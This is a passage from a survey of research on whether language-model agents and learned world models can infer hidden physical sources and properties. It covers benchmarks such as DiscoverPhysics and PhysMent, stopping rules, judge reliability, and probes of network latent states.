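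Under one set of instructions, the models had to estimate the expected information gain of each possible measurement and choose the one with the most gain per unit of cost. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error fell from 38.7 to 0.49 in the condition that combined two altered laws. An error of 38.7 means the model had placed balls far outside the box, so the instructions mostly prevented absurd answers. They made no consistent difference to Gemini 3 Flash in the classical tasks.

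A variant of the test comes closer to inferring a hidden property. The model is given the form of the law and has to estimate one constant, which governs how much a ball's recent acceleration adds to its inertia. Gemini 2.5 Pro was accurate when the constant was zero, as in ordinary physics, and consistently underestimated it otherwise. Jain and colleagues see this as a bias towards standard physics. Weak data could also explain it, since a reasoner who expects ordinary physics should keep its estimate near zero until it has strong evidence for a higher value.

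### Experiments with a simulator

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lets language models intervene in a physics simulator. The test has 105 scenes and gives the model 26 tools for applying forces, moving objects, advancing time and reading off quantities such as velocity. In one scene, the model has to use how the spheres roll to work out which one is hollow.

Twenty of the scenes contain hidden objects, but unlike the hidden source on the table, these become visible when the model calls a tool named `find_objects`. These scenes therefore test whether the model thinks to search and calls the right tool, not whether it can infer an unseen object from the motion of the others.

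Chan and colleagues allowed seven models 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds of tool use. Some models improved a great deal with more rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29.5% of scenes right with 5 rounds and 66.7% with 20, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 40%.

A common failure was to answer without doing the experiment. In one scene, the model had to find the friction between a block and a ramp, which it could do by tilting the ramp until the block slipped. DeepSeek R1 never changed the angle. It calculated a slope from the block's starting coordinates, let the simulation run briefly and submitted 0.24, with three of its five rounds unused.

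The scores also contain errors unrelated to experimenting. In one scene, the researchers set the friction values incorrectly, so the supposedly high-friction block slid 4 metres while the other slid 0.1 metres. The model Kimi K-2.5 identified the contradiction and reported what it had observed, but lost the point because the answer key gave the textbook result. Chan and colleagues also list 150 answers, across 33 scenes, that the automatic grader rejected for their wording or rounding although the physics was right.

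### When to stop

In principle, an agent should stop when no further experiment would raise its expected score by more than the penalty for running it. After the reading of 0.40, the source has a 0.60 probability of being at position 2. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering now has an expected score of 0.60. Releasing one more test particle at 0.5 would raise the chance of a correct answer to about 0.97, so the agent should release it if the penalty is less than 0.37 points. Another test after that could add at most 0.03 points.

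In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026), Sin, Feng and colleagues found that language models with vision often stop experimenting much too early, even when their own notes show that they are unsure. In a simple example, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The model has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, and writes that cups 2 and 4 remain possible. It should lift another cup, but it often guesses 2 or 4 instead.

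The researchers asked three small, openly available Qwen models to list, before each action, the answers they still thought possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the model listed several answers, it gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and test.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix this well, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful conclusion. Sin and colleagues instead scored each action against the evidence available at the time. Their simulator contains the rules of each training task, so after every step it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each possible hidden state. The observations have no noise, so the calculation just eliminates every state that contradicts one of them.

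1. A program called the teacher looks ahead from these exact probabilities. It compares the value of answering now with the value of gathering more evidence, and gives each possible action a probability.
2. The language model writes several alternative next turns from the same point in an episode.
3. Each turn's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gave to its action. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, and naming either one scores −7.42, even if the cylinder is there.
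4. Training makes the turns with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward never depends on the model's written note. The table gives averages over the three models. For the first two tests, the evidence counts as sufficient once one answer has a probability of at least 0.95.

| Percentage of episodes | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered with sufficient evidence, before training | 8 | 0.4 | 36 |
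| Answered with sufficient evidence, after training | 51 | 12 | 74 |
| Correct, before training | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| Correct, after training | 39 | 30 | 59 |

After training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several answers in their own note. Training with a reward for only the final answer lowered average accuracy by 1 or 5 percentage points, depending on the method. Denil and colleagues' agents had learned to stop at sensible times from the same kind of reward, possibly because they lost points for wrong answers, while a wrong answer here earned zero, the same as not answering.

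Only some of these tasks are physical. HiddenGames, the training set, has three tabletop tasks in a robot simulator, including the cups task and one with buttons and lamps. Its other tasks are games such as Minesweeper. Pro-Worlds consists of picture puzzles seen through a small window. RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens and includes finding the odd parcel by weighing, which involves a hidden physical property. The models never trained on RoboQuest. Its simulator provides no exact probabilities, so the researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once the model had seen everything the task required. None of the tasks requires finding an unseen source that moves other objects.

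The training taught the models when to stop but not which experiment to choose. On RoboQuest, about one action in five produced useful evidence both before and after training, and nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from gathering more evidence before answering. The reward explains much of this, because a wasted step scores only slightly worse than the best one, while an early answer scores far worse. On the tabletop tasks, it also makes no difference which new object the model tests, because all of them are equally informative.

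More evidence didn't help when a model misread it. On the tabletop tasks, the two Qwen3-VL models were right only 56% and 52% of the time when they answered with sufficient evidence, compared with 87% for Qwen3.5-4B. When they were wrong, their notes had usually already ruled out the true answer, so they were acting on a mistaken belief.

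## Language-model agents in simulated worlds with unseen sources

An agent can choose its experiments well and stop at a sensible time but still fail if the true explanation isn't among those it is considering. DiscoverPhysics, the set of 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, can reveal this failure because motion in some of the worlds depends on sources or properties that the language model isn't told about. In May 2026, the two best models tested never proposed the hidden sources in the world named after dark matter. Later models have scored much higher overall.

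### From experiments to a submitted law

Wiemann and colleagues run each session in five steps.

1. The model receives a general instruction to discover the laws of a simulated universe, and a description of how to request experiments.
2. In each of up to 16 rounds, it releases test particles. It chooses their starting positions and velocities, the times at which to measure them and, in some worlds, their charges or masses.
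3. The simulator works out the motion and returns the positions and velocities at those times, with a small random error in the positions.
4. The model can write a candidate law as code and ask a tool to fit the law's unknown numbers to the data so far.
5. At the end, the model submits a short explanation and a Python function that predicts the motion. It can leave up to five numbers in the function free.

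The researchers fit those free numbers to the data the model collected, then use the function to predict the paths of new test particles. They divide the mean squared error by the variance of the true paths, so a function that always gave the average position would score about 1. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a human-written scoring guide for that world. For example, if a force fades exponentially with distance, an explanation earns full marks for identifying the fading and roughly how far the force reaches, and 4 to 6 out of 10 for describing an ordinary power law.

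A run passes if its normalised error is below 0.1 and its explanation score is at least 0.9 out of 1. Wiemann and colleagues ran each model five times on every world. The table shows results for the six best of the 11 models.

| Model, May 2026 | Explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
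| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Of the other five models, one passed a single world and four passed none. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, but only about a quarter of its individual runs succeeded. Its lead over GPT-5.5 in single attempts is about five runs in 110. The comparison is also slightly uneven because each model ran at its default reasoning setting, high for Opus 4.7 and medium for GPT-5.5.

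GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four, while its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that it settles on a law early and then refines the numbers. Opus 4.7 kept improving on both measures up to 16 rounds. Both models did better with experiments they chose than with random ones, whereas the open-weight models did about equally well with either.

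Two Opus 4.7 runs in a world called `oscillator`, where the force switches regularly between attraction and repulsion, show how much the choice of experiment can matter. One run measured the test particles over long periods, saw their velocities oscillate and found the law in four rounds. The other guessed a steady attraction from the first data and then measured over shorter and shorter periods. These were too short for the force to reverse, so the data could not have revealed the mistake.

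### Ten hidden sources

In the `dark_matter` world, 20 visible particles and 10 hidden ones act on five test particles with a force proportional to 1/distance. The model controls only the test particles, which are moved by the force but exert none. Unlike the concealed objects in PhysMent, the hidden sources never appear in the data.

The agents proposed no hidden sources in any of the `dark_matter` runs that Wiemann and colleagues analysed. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles stronger than they were. GPT-5.5 added a pull towards the centre of the world or hard-coded the visible particles' orbits.

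These wrong answers can seem to work when a model measures only from far away, because strengthening the visible sources has about the same effect there as adding the hidden ones. Suppose every source has a strength of 1 and accelerates a test particle by 1/distance. At a distance of 100, the 30 sources together produce an acceleration of about 0.30. The 20 visible sources alone would produce about the same acceleration if each had a strength of 1.5.

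The central pull can work for a similar reason. Suppose the ten hidden sources are spread evenly over a disc of radius 10. With a 1/distance force, only the sources nearer the centre than the test particle have a net effect on it. At a distance *r* from the centre, they have a combined strength of 10 × (*r*/10)², so the acceleration is

10 × (*r*/10)² / *r* = *r*/10

This pull grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, like the pull of a spring fixed there. GPT-5.5's central pull had the same form, so the model may have been describing the hidden sources as a smooth average.

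Both approximations fail close to a hidden source. The smooth pull on a test particle 5 units from the centre is 0.5, but a single one of the ten sources, half a unit away, would produce an acceleration of 2. In one run, Opus 4.7 found evidence of such a source when, close to some of the particles, it measured accelerations 6.7 times what the visible sources could explain. It attributed the excess to noise and to the chaotic effects of close encounters.

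Opus 4.7 could have tested that explanation by releasing a test particle from rest at the same spot several times and measuring it soon after each release. Noise would have produced a different excess each time, while a hidden source would have pulled the particle about equally hard in the same direction. The model showed it was capable of this reasoning in another world, where the researchers had raised the noise to 50%. There it noticed that two identical experiments disagreed and planned repeated runs to average out the errors.

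Wiemann and colleagues publish one GPT-5.5 run on `dark_matter` in full. The model described the visible particles as circling the centre together and the test particles as pulled both by them and by a central force. Its predictions for the test particles had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 units, and its explanation scored 2 out of 10.

Even a model that suspected hidden sources might have failed on prediction. Ten sources have 20 coordinates, and the submitted function can have only five free parameters, so the model would have had to work out most of the positions itself and write them into the code. It could still have earned a better explanation score by saying that unseen objects were pulling on the test particles.

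### Three kinds of visible source

In `three_species`, all the objects are visible and only a property is hidden. Thirty fixed particles act on five test particles. The fixed particles come in three kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2, where a negative strength means repulsion. Nobody tells the model that they differ. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed all ten of their runs, each time giving all 30 particles the same strength.

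The mistake is again hard to detect from far away. Ten particles of each kind would have a total strength of 20, so at a distance they would act like 30 particles with a strength of 2/3 each. Releasing a single test particle close to an isolated source would show the difference. Half a unit away, the three kinds would produce accelerations of 2 and 6 towards the source and 4 away from it, and no single strength can both attract and repel. According to Wiemann and colleagues, neither model tried this.

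Two Opus 4.7 runs had already worked out from the data that the particles had different strengths, but dismissed this as overfitting, meaning that the extra numbers were only fitting the noise. The worry was reasonable because a law with 30 adjustable strengths will always fit past data at least as well as a law with one. But the model could have checked by using both laws to predict the next round before running it. In another run, GPT-5.5 never tried a different kind of law, even though four fits in a row left about the same large error.

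These failures suggest that the problem extends beyond invisible objects. In both worlds, the models had to question something they had assumed without being told, either that the visible particles were the only ones or that they were all alike.

### A new law or a new object

In `dark_matter`, the models changed the forces instead of adding an unseen object. Le Verrier did the reverse when he kept Newton's law of gravity and explained Uranus's orbit with an unseen planet, Neptune. Neither approach is always right, since he later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan that does not exist.

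DiscoverPhysics also has worlds in which adding a force is correct. In `hubble`, a central object attracts everything, and space itself pushes particles outwards in proportion to their distance from the centre. An Opus 4.7 run identified both effects, estimated their sizes accurately and scored 10 out of 10. The outward push has the same mathematical form as the central pull GPT-5.5 proposed in `dark_matter`, with the sign reversed, so GPT-5.5's proposal was sensible. But GPT-5.5 also needed an experiment to distinguish a smooth force from several separate sources. It could have released several test particles close together, since a smooth force would accelerate them almost equally and a nearby source would not.

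The instructions may also have led the models to propose new laws, because the wording includes a warning about unfamiliar laws but not about missing objects. A reasoner who took this seriously would initially consider a strange law more likely than an unseen object. Researchers could measure the effect by telling a model that some sources may be invisible, which would turn the task into the announced version.

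### How far to trust the failure counts

To find out why runs failed, Wiemann and colleagues examined every run by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that exceeded the error limit on the 11 public worlds. These were 30 of Opus 4.7's 55 runs and 20 of GPT-5.5's 55. They had Opus 4.7 summarise each transcript and then choose one main cause from a list of seven.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
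| Didn't consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Chose experiments that couldn't separate rival explanations | 8 | 1 |
| Simulated close encounters badly | 2 | 8 |
| Wrote code that didn't match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't act on warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |

Some of these failures came from coding errors. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of five GPT-5.5 runs found the correct law but failed because their code mishandled a test particle heading straight through the source. In one run, the code sent the particle 252 units away.

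The counts are rough. Opus 4.7 classified its own failures as well as a competitor's, and had to pick a single cause even when several contributed. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-classification and try to reduce it by releasing the output for every run. The classifications are also inconsistent. In the table, 15 runs failed mainly because the model didn't consider the right kind of law, but when Opus 4.7 classified the same runs by the stage of reasoning at which they went wrong, it put only 8 under never having considered the right class of hypothesis. The analysis also leaves out runs that predicted well but explained badly, which matters most for GPT-5.5. Specific findings, such as the absence of hidden sources from the submitted laws, are easier to check and deserve more weight than the totals.

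The explanation scores depend on a single judge, which belongs to the same family as the best-scoring model. Wiemann and colleagues note that this judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Opus 4.7's when both had only two, four or eight rounds. That is some evidence against favouritism, but the judge can make other mistakes.

One example is the world `fractional`, where the force comes from a field equation modified to use a fractional Laplacian. In one run, Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square force with a strength of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the run 5 out of 10 because it assumed ordinary physics and missed the modified equation. But in the two-dimensional worlds of DiscoverPhysics, the ordinary equation gives a force that falls as 1/distance, not 1/distance². Raising the Laplacian to the power one-half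 gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/2π, or about 0.159. If this world uses that power, the run found the correct force and failed because it didn't name the equation behind it.

### How models treat contrary evidence

The run that explained away a 6.7-fold excess fits a pattern that Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues found in more than 25,000 runs (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026). They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. One task, working out the structure of an electrical circuit, is closer to the problem of hidden sources. They labelled the steps in the models' transcripts with categories such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction and updating a belief.

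In 68% of transcripts, a model gathered a result and didn't use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in only 26% did it revise a belief because evidence refuted it. Models ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in just 7%. The 68% is a share of transcripts, not of evidence, so a transcript with one unused result counts the same as one with many.

The rates also depend on the task. Models left evidence unused in 82% of transcripts where they only had to carry out a known procedure, and in 60% where they had to form and test hypotheses. The 60% figure is a fairer comparison with DiscoverPhysics, because a scientist following a routine procedure may have no belief to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, labelled the transcripts. DiscoverPhysics also used one of its tested models for labelling.

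Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better *scaffolding*, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, can't fix these problems by itself. In their analysis, the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared just two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither required the model to write down rival hypotheses or predict results. In later work on DiscoverPhysics, a scaffold that required both had much larger effects.

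### Newer models and written hypotheses

That scaffold comes from *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026). It has the language model maintain up to six rival accounts of the world. Each account lists the quantities involved, which of them affect which others, and equations with estimated numbers.

1. The model proposes two to four experiments and records what each account predicts for them.
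2. The system runs the experiment on which the accounts disagree most, giving more weight to the better-supported ones.
3. The model compares the predictions with the results and describes what each account got wrong.
4. It makes the smallest revision that would fix the problem. It may adjust a number, change an equation, or add a quantity that nobody has observed.
5. It checks the revised account against all earlier experiments and discards it if it contradicts them.

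Step 4 lets the model add possibilities missing from its original list, which the ordinary Bayesian update can't do. Zhao and colleagues compared their system with the standard DiscoverPhysics agent, using three OpenAI models released in March, April and July 2026.

| Worlds passed | Standard agent, one attempt | Standard agent, five attempts | EvoSCM, one attempt | EvoSCM, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
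| GPT-5.4 | 1.9% | 9.1% | 38.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.3% | 27.3% | 56.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 72.7% |

The standard agent's single-attempt success rate rose from 1.9% to 34.8% between models released four months apart. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from May. Every five-attempt score in the paper is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues used only the 11 public worlds. GPT-5.5 also scored much lower with the standard agent in this paper than it had in May.

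The paper also reports results with GPT-5.5 after parts of the system were removed. The full system had an average explanation score of 75%. The score fell to 63% with one account instead of six, and also to 63% when the model didn't have to commit to predictions before seeing the results. Choosing experiments at random reduced it to 47%, and replacing the structured accounts with ordinary text reduced it to 48%, both below the standard agent's 52%. Keeping rival explanations was therefore useful mainly when the model wrote them precisely enough to find an experiment that would distinguish them.

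The system also has help that the standard agent lacks. It can run two versions of an experiment with identical random errors, so the errors cancel when it compares them, which isn't possible in a real laboratory. Zhao and colleagues also built in checks suited to these worlds. In those with two particles, for instance, the system tracks whether the model has measured the force over a wide range of distances and, where relevant, at different times. The check on times would have prevented the failed `oscillator` run. Such checks hint at what might be hidden, which makes the task easier than the unannounced version.

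The totals don't show whether any model found the hidden sources in `dark_matter`. In May, every run by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 exceeded the error limit in four of the public worlds. If Zhao and colleagues used the public worlds, GPT-5.6 Sol passed eight of the 11 with EvoSCM, so it passed at least one of those four, but not necessarily one with hidden sources.

In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let models consult notes from earlier practice runs. A language model writes the notes after each batch of runs, recording strategies that worked and mistakes to avoid. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score rose in two worlds without hidden sources, from 0.52 to 0.85 on `oscillator` and from 0.58 to 0.92 on `circle`, where a ring of particles surrounds a central one. The practice and test runs used the same worlds, so the notes may have contained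 parts of the answer as well as advice on how to find it.

Chandra and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, on two hard types of puzzle in which the solver places a ball to set off the right chain of collisions. The model solved at most 6% of either type without experiments, and at least 76% of each when it could experiment and use notes from practice. The result shows how much experiments can help with a known scene, but it doesn't test whether the model would suspect an unseen object, because every object in these puzzles is visible.

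### Tests that reveal more of the problem

Three earlier benchmarks also ask language models to discover physics by gathering data, but tell them which objects or variables matter.

In *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025), the model studies two stars orbiting each other. As in MAD Physics, it chooses when to observe the stars' positions but can't intervene. The benchmark has 50 tasks, such as finding a star's mass or, in some simulations, how far gravity departs from the inverse-square law. Using these tasks with different pairs of stars gives 206 problems. The observed positions contain no measurement error.

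The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 73.9% of problems when it had the complete record of the orbits and 49.4% when it could make only 100 observations. The limit probably reduced performance by more than this difference, because some tasks had a looser accuracy threshold in the limited version. On average, o4-mini-high used only 33 of its 100 observations, and GPT-4o used 12. Koblischke and colleagues found that models tended to stop once they had a plausible answer.

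Models also sometimes assumed a mass instead of working it out from the motion. GPT-4o did this in 33% of its wrong solutions but 5% of its correct ones. Many solutions wrongly assumed that the stars' centre of mass was at the origin or that the pair was not drifting through space. Nobody had told the models to make these assumptions, which they could have checked against the observed positions.

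*NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a familiar law. A model may have to find the altered law in isolation or within a larger system whose other equations it knows. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, points out that the relevant variables in each task are already known. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models solved about 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks and that very slight noise halved their performance. The original tests covered 11 models available in 2025. By November 2026, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) was running newer Gemini models on all 324 tasks, but without noise.

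*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much background information a model receives on 97 problems, in each of which the model must find a formula connecting quantities it can control. Models ran more experiments when they had less background information, and this information mattered most on the harder problems. A researcher could test for hidden sources in the same way, running `dark_matter` first with no hint, then with a hint that the visible particles may not be the only ones, and finally with the number of hidden particles. The first hint that led to success would show what information the model had been missing.

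In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues gave models even less guidance than DiscoverPhysics, which tells the model that there is a law to find. They put models in simulated worlds with altered physics, where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly than light ones, and set them no research task. The models could handle objects and build tools, but had to notice anomalies and decide to investigate them on their own. The models left some anomalies uninvestigated and identified the altered laws only in part.

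## Whether networks hold the hidden quantity and whether they use it

A language model can write that there may be an unseen source, but a network trained to forecast motion outputs only forecasts. To find out whether the network has inferred a hidden mass, researchers can try to decode the mass from its internal activations. They can also vary the true mass and see whether the forecasts change, though the two methods often give different results.

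### Two measurements

A *linear readout* tries to recover a hidden quantity θ from the network's latent state *h* as a weighted sum:

θ̂ = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers leave the network unchanged, fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on some episodes, and score the estimates on others:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(θ − θ̂)² / Σ(θ − θ̄)²

Here θ̄ is the average value of θ. Perfect estimates score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

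*Forecast dependence* is how far the forecasts change with the true quantity, compared with how far the real outcomes change. Tan and colleagues express it as a slope ratio:

*S* = (change in forecast per unit of θ) / (change in real outcome per unit of θ)

Both slopes are calculated with the current motion and the other hidden quantities held constant. If each extra unit of drag shortens the real glides by 10 centimetres and the forecast glides by 4, *S* is 0.4. A negative *S* means the forecasts change in the wrong direction.

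A network can use a quantity that no linear readout can recover. Suppose a network represents the charge of each of two discs as +1 or −1 and multiplies the two numbers to predict whether the discs will attract or repel. Its predictions depend entirely on whether the charges match, but no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the pairs that repel, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), from the pairs that attract, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear readout scores 0.

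A network can also hold information about mass without using it to predict the effect of a push. Some of Tan and colleagues' networks forecast by adding two terms, one calculated from the latent state and one from the planned action. The predicted difference between pushing an object and leaving it alone comes entirely from the second term, so it is the same for heavy and light objects, whatever the latent state contains. In three training runs, the slope ratio for mass was 0.01, 0.00 and −0.01, although a linear readout could recover some information about mass from the same networks.

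### PokeWorld

Tan and colleagues' test, PokeWorld, is the arena described earlier, where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical. An object's velocity **v** follows

*m* d**v**/d*t* = **f**c − γ*m***v** + **f**w

where *m* is the object's mass, γ its drag coefficient, **f**c the force from the finger and **f**w the force from a wall. The finger's force has a size of *k* × *d*^(3/2), where *k* is the contact stiffness and *d* is how far the finger and object overlap. (The simulator also damps contacts slightly.) Stiffness affects the height and length of the brief peak in contact force, but hardly changes where the object goes.

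At each 0.05-second step, the simulator produces a small grey image, the finger's position and velocity, and touch readings that include the peak force. To find out how well mass, drag and stiffness can be inferred from these observations, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network on the true values to estimate each quantity from 16-step windows. In windows that included contact, its *R*² was 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. In windows where the object only glided, its *R*² for drag was 0.99.

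The tested world models never receive the true values. They are *joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs, which predict an embedding (a numerical summary) of a future observation instead of its pixels. An encoder summarises each step, and a transformer combines these summaries with the finger's actions into a latent state. The network uses this state to predict the embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some versions also predict future touch readings or finger motion. The table shows the *R*² of linear readouts on windows with contact, averaged over three training runs.

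| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger, touch | Finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A readout can't recover stiffness from the network in the second row, even though that network receives every touch reading. It can recover stiffness from the network in the fourth row, which never receives touch but has to predict it. The readout's accuracy also depends on how heavily training penalises errors in predicted touch during contact. As Tan and colleagues reduced that penalty from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the *R*² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

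Their explanation is that training rewards a network for keeping a quantity only if it improves the predictions. Stiffness barely changes the future images, so a network that predicts only embeddings gains little by keeping it. Similarly, velocity makes little difference to the next frame but a large difference to the frame 16 steps later. In one set of image-only networks, the velocity readout was 0.30 when the network predicted one step ahead and 0.64 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

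The fourth row also shows that the separate estimator's score isn't an upper limit. With only visual information and the finger's actions, the estimator scored −0.03 on stiffness, far below the world model's 0.43. This is probably because the only visual information Tan and colleagues gave it was the object's path, extracted from the images, whereas the world model also had visual information about how the finger moved during contact.

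### Drag that forecasts follow and readouts miss

The drag readouts in the table are all weak, partly because an object's motion reveals little about its drag while the finger is touching it. The readout from the network with all the inputs and targets was better on pure glides, but still well below the estimator's 0.99. Even so, this network's forecasts of how far the object would glide in the next 16 steps changed with drag almost exactly as the real distances did, with a slope ratio of 1.04. The forecasts were too short on average, though, so a ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy.

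The result holds only for glides already in progress. In another test, where the forecast began while the finger was still pushing the object and the finger then withdrew, the same network's slope ratio for drag was about −0.03. During a glide, a network can extrapolate the slowing in its recent input, so its forecast depends on drag even if it has no lasting estimate of drag to use after the next push.

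A fair target for the slope ratio in the release test is below 1, however. When the observations leave a quantity uncertain, the best forecast moves towards the average, and its slope ratio is roughly the highest *R*² that the observations allow. If that were 0.41, as for the estimator in windows with contact, a good forecaster's slope ratio would also be about 0.41, and the network's −0.03 is far below that.

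Tan and colleagues next tried to make the hidden quantities easier to read by adding training targets that depend directly on each one, such as the change in the logarithm of a gliding object's speed, which is proportional to drag. The table compares the resulting network with a baseline and with a network that received the true values of the hidden quantities as inputs. All three received the object's position and velocity.

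| Measurement | Baseline | Extra targets | True values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness, readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness, slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag, readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag, slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

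The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read out from the network, but changed its forecasts less. The mismatch was worse for ongoing glides, where a readout could recover drag almost perfectly from the network with extra targets, yet that network forecast longer glides for objects with more drag.

All three networks predicted the effect of a push poorly. Their errors were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.65, on a scale where predicting no effect scores 1 and always predicting the average effect scores 0.51. Even supplying the true mass didn't fix this.

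To find out why, Tan and colleagues froze the networks and trained new forecasting parts. Training these parts to predict the difference a push makes, instead of the future embeddings, cut the error from 0.34 to 0.19 for the network with extra targets. The researchers conclude that the prediction target limits the forecasting part's accuracy more than the content of the latent state does.

The new part reached the same overall error, 0.19, on the baseline network as on the network with extra targets, even though the baseline network held very little information about mass. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better use of other information, such as the distance between the finger and the object. The content of the latent state still matters for mass, since the new part's slope ratio for mass was only 0.06 on the baseline network, compared with 0.60 on the network with extra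 targets.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also test a network by briefly retraining it on a new task and seeing how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions with an *R*² above 0.9999, and the researchers wanted to find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics or only how to continue orbits.

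Their method, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, doesn't look inside the network.

1. They make 100 small data sets, each pairing points on 100 orbits with a made-up quantity. The quantity is a simple function of the Newtonian state, which covers positions, velocities and masses.
2. They retrain a separate copy of the network on each data set.
3. They ask every copy for predictions on new orbits.
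4. They check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions across the copies, and compare the results with a model that receives the true state.

A network that organised its knowledge by Newtonian state would generalise from one orbit to others in similar states. This network often made different predictions for such orbits, and its predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states.

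Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to output the force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. The correct formula was Newton's *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search on a model that received the true state found Newton's law every time.

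Part of this failure may come from missing information. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. Two further tests largely avoid this problem. In the first, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and retrained the network on 1% of the points from our own solar system's orbits. Its force predictions were still poor. In the second, they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses, and supplied two correct outputs for each orbit during retraining. The formula they obtained from its force predictions, *m*₁/e^*r*, was also wrong.

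*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeats the orbit experiment and argues that the original network held physical knowledge, but that the retraining meant to measure this knowledge corrupted it. If so, Vafa and colleagues' result shows how the network adapts to retraining, but not what the network held beforehand. The paper recommends fitting linear readouts to the unchanged network instead of retraining it.

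### How design choices change the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised list of numbers. At the start of training, neighbouring bins therefore had no more in common than distant ones, and the network had to learn their order, which it did imperfectly. A linear readout of a bin's coordinate from its list had an *R*² of 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with the learned coordinates became four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately from such distorted coordinates.

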